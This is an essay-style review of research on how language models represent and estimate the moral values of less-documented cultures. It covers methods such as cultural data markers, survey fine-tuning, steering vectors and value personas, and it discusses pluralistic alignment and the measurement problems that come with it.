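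Researchers could avoid much of this problem by comparing values within a country. Forty-eight countries and six values give 288 estimation errors, one for each country and value. For each error, researchers could search the training text of a model such as OLMo, whose training text is public, and count the passages in which people from that country discuss that value, such as Nigerians discussing purity. Income, press freedom and a general habit of agreeing with survey statements are the same for every value in a country, so they could not easily explain why a model estimates Nigerian views on equality better than Nigerian views on purity. If the values estimated more accurately also appeared in more passages, this would be the first direct evidence that text frequency affects how accurately models estimate a population's moral values.

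## Methods for strengthening weakly represented cultures

Developers can try to improve how a model handles less-documented cultures by changing its training data, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its hidden states or its prompt. Researchers have tried all four, mostly testing the results on etiquette, everyday facts, creative writing and survey opinions rather than moral norms.

### Collecting and labeling training data

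The most direct remedy for scarce text is for members of a community to write more of it. In the Culture Funnel audit, datasets whose prompts came from people in many countries had several times the cultural content of standard post-training data. Sahu and colleagues point out that translating an existing dataset doesn't add cultural content, because a math problem has no more of it in Swahili than in English. They consider community-sourced data ideal but too expensive to collect for every region and subject. The audit didn't compare models trained with and without such data, so it can't show how much the data helps.

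Reaching weakly represented communities is also difficult. Sahu and colleagues recruited 81 people through social media for a survey about where AI needs better cultural awareness. Of the 76 who gave their region, 44 lived in the United States or Canada and four in Africa. A project that recruited writers the same way would reproduce much of the imbalance it was meant to correct.

As a cheaper alternative, Sahu and colleagues added cultural markers to data they already had. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci, a standard instruction dataset, into the 66 other languages of Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, which produced about 3.1 million samples. They then gave each prompt and answer the audit's tags for subject, task, location and kind of cultural content. A question about wedding gifts in Egypt, for example, would get the location "Egypt" and a tag for social interaction.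 They removed all tags from half of the prompts, so the model had to learn to infer the tags from the question and write them before its answer.

They trained the base version of Tiny Aya on this data with and without markers. In a separate experiment, they further trained the finished version, Tiny Aya Global, on only the samples with cultural content, without markers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

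| Test | Base model, no markers | Base model, markers | Finished model | Finished model, extra cultural data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 65.4 | 73.4 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday facts) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| BBQ (avoiding stereotypes) | 41.3 | 47.3 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| GMMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 47.2 | 53.5 | 51.9 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 55.1 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 55.1 |

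Markers raised scores by 8 percentage points on NormAd, 6 on BBQ and 2.3 on GMMLU. Extra cultural data barely changed the cultural scores and lowered the other two. But the two experiments started from different models, and the finished model had less room to improve on most tests, so the results don't show that markers work better than more data. The extra data was only the cultural part of the translated Dolci prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about text that communities write themselves. Sahu and colleagues note that other teams have had more success with carefully curated cultural data.

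The gain on NormAd also depends on whether the models reason step by step before answering. A typical item describes Emily taking a box of pastries to a friend's house in Zimbabwe and asks whether this is socially acceptable. With step-by-step reasoning, the model trained with markers scored 64.7%, compared with 68.6% for the one trained without them, and the loss for African countries was 8 points. Without such reasoning, the gain was smallest for African countries (5.1 points) and largest for the Asia-Pacific region (11.4 points). These figures come from single training runs. The instructions for the tagging model also included example questions from NormAd and BBQ but apparently none from BLEnD, so the tags may suit the two tests that improved.

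Markers did not narrow the gap between countries on everyday facts. Accuracy on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic fell from 10% to 8%, while accuracy on questions about the United States stayed at about 60%. A marker that identifies a sample as being about Ethiopia can't add facts about Ethiopian food that the sample doesn't contain.

### Training on survey answers

Surveys record what people in a population think, so training on them could teach a model values that are missing from its other training text. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested this with a World Values Survey question about how important God is in the respondent's life, rated from 1 to 10. They defined 63 groups by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. Each model answered 100 times as a member of each group.

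To compare a model's answers with those of real respondents, let *F(k)* be the share of answers at or below *k*. The distance between the two is

*d = (1/9) Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|*, summed over *k* from 1 to 9

The distance is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and 1 when everyone in the group answers 1 and the model always answers 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% chose 10, but Bielik-11B, a Polish model, answered 5 about 90% of the time. The distance between the group's answers and the model's was 0.365.

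Czolgowski and Iyasele then picked the five groups that each model simulated worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B. They trained each model on its groups' most common answers to other survey questions, excluding any about religion. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training took about 1,000 examples and less than 15 minutes on one chip. The table shows the average change in distance on the question about God, so negative numbers are improvements.

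| Groups | Bielik-11B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −16.8% (Americans) | +13.9% (Chinese) |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved for all five of its targeted groups, and Czolgowski and Iyasele take this as evidence of cultural learning because the training data contained no questions about religion. The changes for the other groups suggest instead that Bielik simply began to give higher numbers for nearly everyone. This made it more accurate for Americans and Slovaks, whose answers average 6.7 and 6.4, and less accurate for Chinese respondents, whose answers average 2.8. If the model had learned how Americans differ from other people, its answers for Chinese groups should have stayed about the same.

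The 50% figure is large partly because Bielik started close to Chinese respondents, at an average distance of 0.173. But the absolute increase in that distance, 0.077, was still larger than the 0.058 decrease for the targeted Americans. After training, the five groups Bielik simulated worst were all older Chinese people. A test that averaged over all the untargeted groups found no significant change, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the increase for Chinese respondents.

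Training made Qwen3-4B worse even for the groups the training targeted. The researchers suggest that the model may be too small or that its earlier post-training may have made it harder to change, but they can't separate these explanations. The study also used only one question and three countries, all with plenty of text. Still, Ramezani and Xu found a similar trade-off for moral norms, where fine-tuning on survey data improved results across countries but worsened them for English norms.

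Developers can train separate added weights for each population and switch between them, so that training on Americans can't distort the answers for Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe two such projects, CultureLLM, which has a set of weights for each culture, and OpinionGPT, which lets users choose among eleven perspectives. With this method, someone has to decide which set applies to a given user.

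### Strengthening cultural features

Researchers can also change a model's hidden states as it writes, without changing its weights. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into features. Typically, at most a few hundred of the tens of thousands of features are active at once (*Language Defaults Before Content*, 2026), so researchers can work out what each feature responds to from the texts that activate it most.

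Khanuja and colleagues used the features to build what they call Cultural Embeddings:

1. They gathered about 200 statements on each of 22 countries. Half came from an existing collection, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, with instructions to avoid country names and famous facts.
2. They ran the statements through a model and recorded how strongly each one activated each feature.
3. They kept the features that best predicted which country a statement was about. A feature for baseball might pass this test, but one for breakfast would not if it was equally active for every country.
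4. They averaged the remaining features for each country and subtracted the average for all the others.
5. They converted the difference into a vector *v* and added it to the hidden state *h* as the model wrote:

*h′ = h + αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the change.

Some of the features reflect real cultural ties. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil. Other features look more like an outsider's view of a country. Russia's most distinctive features concern sanctions and international relations, not food or customs. This is consistent with their coming from text about Russians rather than text by them, since foreign news about Russia covers sanctions far more than family life.

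To test the method, the team gave models prompts with no cultural content, such as "Write me a short story about a boy and his kite." They compared the answers produced with the vector to ordinary answers to prompts that began with a sentence such as "I am from Egypt." Two language models judged which answer represented the country more faithfully and which used rarer cultural details. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the vector without naming the country won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%, and won 53% and lost 17% on rarity. Adding the vector and naming the country won 55% on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

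These results probably overstate the advantage of steering. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest steering strength at which the steered answers scored higher on faithfulness than answers to prompts that named the country. If they chose it using the same prompts they then used for the comparison, as seems likely, the comparison was biased in favor of steering. They also report that steering made the model's answers much less concentrated on American and British culture, but they measured this with the same features that steering strengthens, so some improvement was inevitable.

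The effect varied by country. Thailand gained the most, with 19 wins and 3 losses in 25 comparisons on faithfulness. For Egypt and Israel, the method did worse than a prompt that named the country, with 5 wins and 11 losses for Egypt. Combining the two methods removed this disadvantage. The researchers don't know why the method did worse alone. One possible reason is that Egypt and Turkey share a feature for Islam among their most distinctive, and it doesn't identify either country.

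Khanuja and colleagues conclude that models often have rare cultural knowledge they don't express, and that this varies by culture. The method can't create a concept the model lacks, because it relies on features the model already has. But the statements may supply some knowledge of which features belong together. If several of them mention offerings of lotus flowers in Thailand, the vector could make the model write about lotus flowers even if it had never linked them to Thailand. Veselovsky and colleagues provided better evidence of stored knowledge when they tested a vector on Russia that they had built entirely from other countries, since that vector couldn't have supplied links to Russia in this way.

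The method is also hard to extend to the cultures that need it most. The researchers left out every country with fewer than 500 statements in the collection, and none of the remaining 22 is in sub-Saharan Africa. The method also requires the autoencoder to have a feature for the culture being strengthened. *Multilingual Steering by Design* warns that vectors from autoencoders trained only on English can activate features tied to English without isolating the intended language. The same could happen with rarely documented cultures, though that paper is about languages.

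### Naming a country and describing its people

Naming a country in the prompt is the easiest method and needs no access to a model's internals. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, Tao and colleagues found that it brought the answers of later GPT models closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries. But it usually doesn't move the answers far enough. When Abels and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B to answer as the average person from a particular country, its answers moved toward that country on the cultural map but consistently fell short of it.

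Abels and colleagues therefore describe people's values in the prompt instead of relying on how the model represents a country. To simulate Ghana, they sample real Ghanaian respondents from the World Values Survey and use their answers to the ten questions behind the map. They turn each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and a respondent's ten sentences form a persona. The model answers a new question as each persona, and the researchers average the probabilities it gives each option across personas.

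The sentences need careful wording because a model will infer too much from them. If it is told only that someone opposes homosexuality, it may answer every other question as a strong conservative would. Sentences written to discourage such inferences gave more accurate results.

The team tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, on 35 other survey questions in ten countries. In most combinations of model and country, personas built from values produced smaller errors than naming the country or describing people by age, sex and education. Errors fell most for countries with little text, such as Ghana, so the gap between these countries and well-documented ones shrank greatly. Adding the country's name to a persona made only a modest difference, so most of the information came from the described values. Giving the models raw survey answers worked less well than giving them sentences.

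The simulated answers still varied less than people's. The usual fix is to raise the temperature, a setting *T* that evens out the probabilities, but this also tends to pull the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues add a correction. If the model gives option *k*, with value *rₖ*, the probability *pₖ*, the new probability is

*qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(βrₖ)*

They choose *β* so that the average stays the same. The table shows an invented question with four options and *T* = 2.

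| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 4% | 16% | 64% | 16% | 2.92 |
| Higher temperature only | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 2.78 |
| With the correction | 8% | 19% | 46% | 27% | 2.92 |

*T* was chosen for each question using people's answers to the other questions. This brought the spread of the simulated answers much closer to that of the real answers.

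Value personas improve a model's population estimates but not its default values, and they require survey data. Researchers can build them for Ghana, where interviewers have already asked people about their values, but not for a community that no survey has covered. Such a community is likely to have little training text as well. Abels and colleagues caution that accurate averages don't mean accurate predictions for individuals, and that simulated answers should not replace public consultation.

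Some errors may come from how a model generates answers rather than from what it has learned. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Meister and colleagues, who found that models could often describe a group's range of opinion better than they could reproduce it one answer at a time. Asking a model what percentage of people would choose each option may therefore give a better estimate than asking it to play a respondent many times.

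### Adding knowledge or bringing it out

The methods differ in what they bring in from outside the model, and this limits what they can do when it lacks knowledge.

| Method | What comes from outside | Can it add missing knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Community-written data | Text by members of the population | Yes |
| Cultural markers | Tags on existing data | No, but they may help a model learn what the data contains |
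| Survey fine-tuning | Survey answers | Only on subjects the survey covers |
| Cultural Embeddings | Statements about a country | Hardly, except for links between features |
| Naming a country | The name | No |
| Value personas | Respondents' survey answers | Only about the values described, and only within that prompt |

Suppose a Malawian asks whether missing a neighbor's funeral goes against *umunthu*, and the model has learned only a textbook definition of the word. Naming Malawi in the prompt would probably bring out that definition. A persona could specify that the user is religious and trusts few strangers, but none of its ten survey questions is about funerals or neighbors. A steering vector might add village scenes to the answer. Of these methods, only supplying text in which Malawians discuss such cases could teach the model when people excuse an absence.

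If a model was trained on many discussions of a culture's moral concepts but still gives generic advice, a prompt or a steering vector might be enough, so developers should try these simpler methods first.

### Whether gains carry over to moral norms

A model can improve on one kind of cultural knowledge without improving on another. In the marker experiment, the etiquette score rose by 8 points while the score for everyday facts fell by 1. Etiquette is closer to morality than food is, but gains in etiquette may not extend to moral concepts. Breaches of etiquette, such as bringing the wrong gift, are less serious than moral wrongs such as betraying a brother, and people who share table manners may disagree about abortion.

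Four of the 35 questions in the persona study ask for moral judgments, on tax cheating, bribery, divorce and suicide. Abels and colleagues found improvements on most questions but don't discuss these four separately. The personas may well help more with divorce than with bribery, because they already include views on homosexuality and abortion.

Czolgowski and Iyasele summarize a study by Jinnai in which a model trained on English data that reflected Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese data that reflected Western norms. This suggests that the moral content of the data matters more than its language. If this holds for other cultures, Malawians could write about *umunthu* in English and still improve how well a model represents it, which would make data collection easier. Japan is well documented, though, so the training may have drawn on concepts the model already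 had.

### Whether steering produces stereotypes

Published examples suggest that strengthening cultural features can produce caricatures. Asked to review an imaginary gadget, Gemma-2-9B first described a device that turns brainwaves into music. With the Indian vector, it reviewed a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" scented with turmeric. When the prompt also named India, it reviewed a divine flute "From the house of Lord Krishna". In the kite story, combining the Egyptian vector with a prompt that named Egypt produced a boy called Ka-Ra, whose kite has hieroglyphs and a picture of the god Horus, details that reflect ancient Egypt more than the lives of boys in Cairo today.

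The judges scored these answers higher for faithfulness than the unsteered ones, giving the flute 8 out of 10 and the brainwave device 2. But an Indian engineer might well invent a device that reads brainwaves. The judges seem to have rewarded visible signs of a culture, although they were told to look for nuance and accuracy. They were also language models, so they may share the steered model's stereotypes. Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge that too much steering could produce caricatures and recommend involving people from the cultures concerned, but they didn't measure stereotyping.

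The risk of stereotyping depends on the vector. Veselovsky and colleagues built one from prompts with and without a country name, and it led to stories that seemed less stereotypical than those from naming the country. Cultural Embeddings are designed to capture whatever distinguishes a country from the others, which favors the exotic over the ordinary.

This could do more harm with moral concepts than in a story about a kite. The features that most distinguish a population's morality from everyone else's may be a small part of it. A vector built this way might make a model bring up family honor in every answer to a Turkish user, even when the user only asks whether to report a colleague for stealing. To check for this, researchers could ask people from the country to rate separately whether steered moral advice sounds like their culture and whether they would give it themselves.

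## What uneven representation means for pluralistic alignment

A developer who wants a model to serve people with differing values has to decide what the model should do when those people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism, and a weakly encoded moral concept can cause each to fail in a different way.

### Three forms of pluralism

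Suppose a Malawian office worker asks a model whether it is wrong to miss a neighbor's funeral for a meeting.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

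Under steerable pluralism, someone names a perspective, such as *umunthu* or Catholic teaching, and the model answers faithfully from that perspective.

Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would. If 60% of Malawians would call missing the funeral wrong, the model should do so in 60% of its replies. Let *P(y)* be the share of people who give answer *y*, and *Q(y)* the probability that the model gives it. A common measure of failure is the total variation distance,

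*TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|*

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

### Covering the range of views

A model that encodes *umunthu* weakly might leave out the view that someone who stays away from the funeral fails as a person, or reduce it to a line about "respecting local customs". The answer would still look balanced. The Malawian might notice the gap, but a foreign colleague who asked the same question would have no reason to suspect one.

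Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested whether people find their own views in models' answers. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other subjects. Participants wrote down their views, rated how well eight models' answers represented those views, and voted on one another's statements. They used the votes to group people with similar views, and counted a group's view as covered by an answer if the group rated that answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

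The average model covered 39% of the views. On gun control, for example, participants held six distinct views, so an answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each view by its number of supporters would raise the score to 0.66.

With that weighting, the models averaged 0.48. A model that covered only the largest group's view on every question would have scored 0.52, so models often failed to represent even the most common view. Part of the shortfall may be noise, since people who share a view can disagree about whether an answer expresses it.

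A model that sounds neutral doesn't necessarily cover a wide range of views. Among seven of the models, those that a different group of Americans had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer views, but with so few models, the correlation of −0.41 could easily be due to chance.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and an American sample can't show whether models omit Malawian views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and found only four that tested Overton pluralism against the views of an actual population. None of the four tested countries or subgroups separately, so there is still little testing of the kind that would best reveal a missing moral concept.

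Post-training may help with this form of pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that post-trained models give longer answers that combine what a base model would spread over several replies. But this won't help much with the *umunthu* argument if the base model hardly ever produces it. Models can also cover fewer views once a user has revealed a belief, as *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found, so a Malawian who says that missing funerals is wrong may not hear the views of Malawians who disagree.

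### Answering from a chosen perspective

A model that encodes *umunthu* weakly would probably offer general advice about kindness and community when asked to answer from that perspective. A user who grew up with the concept would recognize this as an outsider's summary, but someone who wanted to learn about it would probably accept the answer.

Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to finding this problem. Value Kaleidoscope, as *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes it, pairs 31,000 scenarios with moral perspectives. A model might have to decide whether "the right to life and wellbeing" supports or opposes stealing food to feed orphans. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) builds a similar test from dialogues annotated with moral rules of thumb. Ideas such as the right to life are common in English text, so a good score on them is weak evidence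 that a model represents rarer concepts well.

A model can also change its answer without getting any closer to the people it is supposed to represent. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing distances from a group's real answers before and after the prompt names the group:

*improvement = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)*

A negative result means that steering made the model less accurate, as it would if the group's name mainly brought out a stereotype.

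Users could try to correct a weak default by giving examples of what they value, but post-training seems to make models worse at learning from such examples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of examples, such as one person's survey answers, and had them predict the next one. Instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. On answers to the World Values Survey, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. Training the base models on many datasets in which people's answers differ avoided this drop.

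Refusals make it harder to tell whether a model represents a position poorly. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian positions. The user gets no argument in either case, but a developer needs to know which it is, because a model may encode a position well and still decline to argue for it.

### Matching a population's answers

A single user can't see a distributional failure, because one reply doesn't show how often the model would give a different one. It matters when someone relies on many replies at once, as a ministry would when simulating a public consultation, or when millions of people ask the same question.

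*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets whose participants come from more than 130 countries. A model scores 100 if it matches participants' answers perfectly and 0 if it does only as well as giving every option the same probability. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below 0. Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them where people were most divided.

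Scores also fell when models simulated a particular group instead of the general population, by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are and 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues picked questions on which groups differ most, so typical drops are probably smaller. Still, it is worrying that the largest drop involves religion, because religious practice is closely tied to purity and family duties.

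Newer models can do very well on well-documented populations. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had an average total variation distance of about 0.06 from the answers to European opinion surveys after seeing a few examples. But newer models aren't always better. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which compared simulated and real participants in 15 social science studies, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all distorted the distribution of people's answers more than the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did. Neither result is specifically about moral concepts.

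The populations that models match best are not always Western. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports consistently poor matches with Bangladesh, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Myanmar. But in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), Claude was closest to people in Africa and in South and Central America, while Qwen, a Chinese model, was closest to North Americans and Western Europeans.

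A model's predictions can be a small distance from a group's actual answers and still leave out a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% has a distance of only 0.1, but it leaves out the view held by 10% of the group.

The usual distance measures can hide the loss of differences between countries. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, simulated respondents from six countries with four open models and measured how much the countries' answers differed. On World Values Survey questions, respondents with detailed invented personas preserved only 14% to 28% of the differences between real countries. Prompts that named only the country inflated the differences to between 184% and 461% of their real size. Yet the detailed personas came closer to each country's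 real answers on the usual distance measures than the country-only prompts did.

The personas' traits were drawn without regard to country, so some flattening was inevitable. A lack of variety within countries may partly explain the inflated figures. If nearly all of a model's simulated Kenyans give one answer and nearly all its simulated Germans give another, the two countries will look far more different than they are.

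### A worked example of a strong default

A simple formula shows how a weakly encoded concept could produce some of these errors. Suppose a model's estimate for a group mixes the group's true score with the model's own default:

*estimate = w × truth + (1 − w) × default*

The weight *w* stands for how strongly the model's knowledge of the group influences the estimate. This is an illustration, and no one has fitted it to data.

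In this example, the score is how important a group considers communal duties, from 1 to 5. The true score is 4.0 and the default is 3.0. The same mixing can apply to the shares of a group that choose each answer to the funeral question.

| | Communal duty | "Wrong" | "Depends" | "Fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's true answers | 4.0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model's default | 3.0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
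| Estimate with *w* = 0.9 | 3.9 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Estimate with *w* = 0.4 | 3.4 | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The error in the score is 0.1 with the high weight and 0.6 with the low one. Two groups that care equally about communal duty would therefore appear to differ by half a point because the model represents one of them more accurately. On the funeral question, lowering the weight raises the total variation distance from 0.05 to 0.30 and makes "fine" the model's most common answer, though only one in ten people in the group believes it.

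If a group's true score were 3.0, the estimate would be exactly right for any *w*, even if the model contained no information about the group.

Changing the default is a poor substitute for raising *w*. A default of 4.0 would remove the error for this group even if *w* stayed at 0.4, but it would double the error, from 0.6 to 1.2, for another group with the same weight and a true score of 2.0.

Some real errors look like this. When Abels and colleagues named a country in the prompt, the model's answers moved only part of the way toward that country's values. The formula can't account for exaggeration, however, because an estimate beyond the true score would require a *w* above 1. A low *w* could also come from either scarce text or post-training, and the formula doesn't separate the two.

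### Describing a norm and endorsing it

Some people hold that developers owe all users equal representation. They think a Malawian who relies on the same assistant as an American should not get worse moral advice because fewer people have written in Chichewa than in English. Sorensen and colleagues add that exposure to diverse views improves deliberation, and that unfairness grows when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. They also argue that a model is of little use to people who don't share its values if it has been trained so heavily toward those values that nobody can steer it toward others.

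Equal representation can mean several things. Suppose three communities rate two possible answers out of 10. The first answer gets 9, 9 and 2, and the second gets 6 from each. The first has the higher average, but the second is better for the worst-served community. Equal representation could also mean giving every view equal space, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one view into two would then increase its influence even though nobody had changed their mind.

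Others object that a model can describe a norm accurately without endorsing it, and that copying local majorities can do harm. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* reports that only 23% of World Values Survey respondents in Tajikistan said a man is never justified in beating his wife. Most chose an answer between "never" and "always". A model that matched this distribution would tell most Tajik women who asked that such violence is sometimes justified. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest limiting a model to reasonable answers before matching how often people give them.

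This is a strong objection to distributional pluralism as a way of giving advice, but a much weaker one to encoding a population's concepts clearly. A woman who wants to argue with her in-laws about a husband's authority needs a model that represents their reasons, including the ones she rejects, and so does a social worker. A model that represents the norm only as a stereotype would be less useful to both of them and no safer.

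The harder disagreement is about who decides which norms a model may describe but not follow. Defenders of universal limits can appeal to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had early support from African, Asian and Latin American states. Critics can reply that most of Africa was under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted it in 1948. People who accept the same limits may still disagree about questions those limits leave open, such as whether a model should advise a daughter to put her parents' wishes before her career.

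### WEIRD answers and human rights

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models less aligned with WEIRD countries are more likely to violate human rights. They compared five models' survey answers with those of people in each country. They also had three language models judge whether each model answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of a regional charter, and took the majority verdict. These judgments matched human ones on 91% of a sample of 150 answers.

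The second column shows how closely the ranking of countries by similarity to the model matches the split between Western and other countries. A higher number means a stronger lean toward the West. The other columns show the percentage of answers judged to violate each document.

| Model | Lean toward Western countries | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
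|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues found that less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, and conclude that aligning with WEIRD values is not always bad. They suggest training models on written human rights principles, though they expect this to resolve only part of the tension.

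The figures support the first conclusion only weakly. Under the Universal Declaration, GPT-3.5, the most Western model, and Qwen, one of the least Western, had almost equal violation rates. Under all three regional charters, BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. Much of the reported difference comes from GPT-4's low rates, and GPT-4 was also one of the judges. GPT-4 was also more capable than BLOOM, which may explain its answers better than its Western lean does.

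Some of the violations are real concerns, such as the answers from GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreeing that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. Others are doubtful, because the answer describes a practice without approving of it. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights.

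The study also measured default answers in five models that are now old. It can't show that a model with a clearer concept of Malawian or Tajik morality would be more likely to act on the harmful parts of that morality.

### Who speaks for a population

Measuring pluralism requires choosing a group of people to compare the model with, and that choice is partly political. A government, a council of elders, the respondents to a national survey and young people on social media could each claim to represent Malawian morality, and they would disagree. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and leave the question open. The choice is hard even for one user. A Nigerian nurse in London who asks in English about caring for her father might want Yoruba, Christian or British views, or all of them.

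A population average can hide a model's errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other choosing option A. A model that reverses the two groups matches the overall 50% exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. If the groups were a country's men and women, the model would appear perfectly aligned with the national population while getting the majority choice of both men and women wrong.

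Dividing people into smaller groups doesn't solve this, because each group has fewer respondents and its average becomes less certain. Group labels can also be misleading, since a model that always gives Muslims and Christians in the same town different answers will be wrong wherever the two groups agree.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would avoid some of these problems. Researchers would ask several well-sampled groups the same contested question, collect the views people in each group hold, and record which of those views each group considers defensible. A Malawian who rejects the usual view of funerals would then count as evidence about Malawian morality instead of noise.

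### Moral concepts that many cultures share

If populations share most of their moral concepts, uneven representation would be less of a problem, because models appear able to carry moral distinctions from one language to another. In the worked example, a low *w* does no harm when a group's true score is close to the default. Uneven representation would then matter mainly where a population differs from those that shaped the model's default.

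Moral differences between groups may be hard to find because people can share a concept but apply it differently. The human rights charters in Zhou and colleagues' study agree on dignity and equality, but the African charter gives more weight to collective rights and the Southeast Asian one to state sovereignty. A model that has learned "dignity" mostly from texts about individuals could explain the word correctly in any language and still misjudge a dispute over communal land.

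Shared concepts also make errors harder to notice. A model that has learned from English text that a neighbor's death creates obligations may tell the Malawian office worker to send flowers and a kind note, and an American reader would see nothing missing from that advice. If the model had never learned about these obligations, its advice would sound strange to almost everyone.
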